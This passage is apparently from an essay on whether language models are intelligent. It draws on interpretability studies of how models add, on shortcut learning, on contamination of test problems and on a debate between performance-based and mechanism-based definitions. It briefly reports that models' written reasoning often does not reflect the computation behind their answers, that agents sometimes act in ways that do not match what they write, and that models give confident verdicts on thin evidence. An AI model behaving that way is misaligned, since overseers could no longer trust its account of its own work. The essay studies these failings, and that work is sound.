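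A table of all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 999 would need a million entries. Three groups that each handle one pair of digits need to cover only 300 combinations. Each group might still work like a small table, but people also memorise sums such as 7 + 1 = 8 and use them in longer ones.

Completely separate groups would get some sums wrong. They would add 347 and 238 to get 575 instead of 585, because nothing would carry the 1 from 7 + 8. A model that gets the right answer must therefore handle the carry somehow. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites a study that found parts of a model that direct carries to the right place. When models make mistakes, they typically get a single digit wrong, and another study it cites attributes this to models treating each digit separately.

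In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic described a somewhat different method in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Modular Arithmetic*, Claude uses one pathway to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out its last digit. For 36 + 59, suppose the first pathway puts the answer in the range from 88 to 97. The second uses only the 6 and the 9 to determine that the answer ends in 5. The only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

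*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for the same features in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The researchers found different neurons that track the answer's last digit, its tens digit, and whether it is even. These neurons are evidence that the model was calculating. Even a perfect score on the sums would not have shown this, because a computer could easily store all 10,000 answers.

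Some researchers propose that models represent numbers along a rising spiral and find the last digit of a sum much as a clock would. On a dial with ten evenly spaced marks, moving the pointer 6 marks from 0 and then 9 more takes it around one and a half times and leaves it at 5, the last digit of 15. If the pointer also rose as it turned, its height would show roughly how large the number was.

Llama also seems to use arithmetic on questions that don't look like sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that it uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months. To find the month six months after August, for example, a model could add 6 to 8 and convert 14 into February. Block's machine never does anything like this, because nothing it stores for one conversation helps it with another.

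These findings are good evidence that a language model isn't a table of stored conversations, but much weaker evidence that it is intelligent. A calculator also has a general method for adding, and Chen and colleagues use it as their example of something without general intelligence. Ben can therefore accept all of this research and still ask whether models use general methods for harder tasks, such as judging an argument or planning deliveries.

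Asking a model how it reached an answer is an unreliable way to find out. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect the computation that produced its answer, and that larger models can be worse in this respect than smaller ones. The transcript of a debate between copies of a model can also mislead, because it may look like people persuading one another even when the discussion adds very little. In studies of standard debates between similar models, a round of discussion left their beliefs, on average, where they started. Models that lean 60 per cent towards an answer before a round can be expected to lean about 60 per cent towards it afterwards, so a simple vote does nearly as well as a debate.

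### Shortcuts and new problems

Other studies suggest that models sometimes get the right answer in the wrong way. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus mention medical tests on which models stay accurate even without key information, yet become unstable after minor changes. If a student correctly answers questions about a passage that is missing from her exam paper, she has probably found clues in the questions, so her mark is weak evidence of how well she reads.

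Centaur, a language model trained on over ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments, shows a similar pattern. It predicts people's choices on new tasks better than models that psychologists designed for those tasks. But Richardson and colleagues report that its predictions often still fit when the task's instructions are missing or misleading. People need the instructions to know what they are choosing, so Centaur must be relying on something else, perhaps regularities in the choices themselves.

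Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models tended to give confident verdicts anyway. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour can hide very different processes. But the difference did show up in behaviour once researchers measured confidence as well as verdicts. Anna has argued throughout that a better test would reveal differences that matter.

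A good way to look for shortcuts is to change a problem slightly. In a false-belief test, for example, a man puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, and someone moves it to a cupboard. The test-taker has to say where the man will look when he returns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models have passed such tests, but that small changes can make them answer wrongly, and that models acting as agents sometimes do things that don't match what they write. Chen and colleagues can fairly reply that people have biases and false memories too. Still, a person who understands the original story will usually answer correctly if the story has keys instead of chocolate. A model that fails after such a change probably didn't solve the original problem the way we assumed.

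It can be hard to tell whether a problem is new to a model. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* quotes an early 2026 paper about AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. People had announced AI-assisted work on four of these problems as new, but others found that it repeated published results. The researchers thought that many of the remaining solutions had probably occurred to someone before, and that the right expert could have solved any of the problems easily. But a model might repeat a result without having remembered it, just as mathematicians sometimes rediscover theorems independently. To find out which had happened, we would need to know whether the earlier proof was in the training data and whether the model used it. Stored answers less easily explain the best models' success at the secret games of ARC-AGI-3, though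 practice on similar games may have helped.

Several commenters at Leiter Reports say that language models can only interpolate, meaning that they fill gaps between examples they have seen and can't go beyond them. Another commenter replies that in problems with many features, almost everything new counts as going beyond the examples. Suppose that a new item has a 98 per cent chance of falling within the range already seen on any one feature. If there are 1,000 independent features, the chance that it falls within the range on all of them is

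0.98^1000 ≈ 1 in 600 million

So if models could only interpolate in this sense, they would almost never handle anything new. The critics presumably mean that models succeed only when a new problem is similar enough to an old one. That may be true, but the critics then need to say which similarities matter, and that depends on how the model works.

Anna's examiners could at least mark familiar and unfamiliar problems separately. Her system solved 182 of 200 problems, or 91 per cent. Suppose that 150 of the problems have close copies in its training data and that it got all of those right. In that case, it solved only 32 of the other 50, or 64 per cent, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. It passed the exam, which has a pass mark of 80 per cent, but it would probably fail one with only new problems.

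### Meaning, evidence or neither

Richardson and colleagues make mechanism part of the definition of intelligence. They hold that intelligence is a process of trying something, meeting resistance, revising and trying again, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of that process. They call two systems with the same outputs "weakly equivalent", and "strongly equivalent" if their processes also share seven features, including tolerating uncertainty, returning to a task over time and deciding which problems are worth solving. A brain and a computer could share these features while working very differently in their details. Richardson and colleagues think that agentic AI systems have some of these features and only appear to have others, and that none of them frames the problem it is solving.

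The list is helpful, but it seems odd to treat the process as intelligence itself. If one woman solves a puzzle at once and her friend needs six attempts, the friend has gone through more of the process, yet most people would call the first woman more intelligent. Richardson and colleagues could answer that she failed earlier, during years of practice. But a model's training might count in the same way, and they accept that machine learning by trial and error includes part of the process.

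What a machine has already done has the same consequences whatever mechanism produced it. A commenter on Feser's blog points out that if computers could do every human job, or invent a technology that wiped us out, the consequences would be enormous whether or not they were "really" intelligent. Someone might conclude that mechanism doesn't matter at all, but an employer deciding whether to rely on a machine has to predict how it will do at work nobody has tested it on.

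Knowing the mechanism can also help predict how a model will do on those untested cases. If Claude adds by combining a rough size with an exact last digit, an error in the rough size should tend to produce answers that are wrong by a multiple of ten, such as 85 or 105 instead of 95. If another model treats digits separately, it will probably have trouble when a carry passes through several places, as in 49,997 + 8. A tester who knows this can include such sums in a test instead of waiting for the model to make a mistake in real use.

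The way a model learned can support predictions too. The law professor Brian Leiter says on his blog that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He explains that models learn from judges' written opinions, which sometimes leave out the policy or political reasons for a decision. Another commenter objects that this would show ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. Either way, a firm that wants to forecast a court's decisions now knows more about where a model is likely to go wrong.

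Anna can accept all of this and still define intelligence by performance. An engineer may define a safe bridge as one that won't collapse under any permitted load. She can't try every load, so she tests a few and checks the girders for rust. She cares about rust because it could affect the bridge's performance, even though her definition doesn't mention it. Anna can care about memorised answers, missing carries and clues in the wording of questions in the same way.

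Anna and Ben will then agree about much of what to investigate. They will still disagree about a system if they both already know how it performs on every problem anyone could set. Anna would no longer need to know how it works, while Ben would want to look inside before calling it intelligent.
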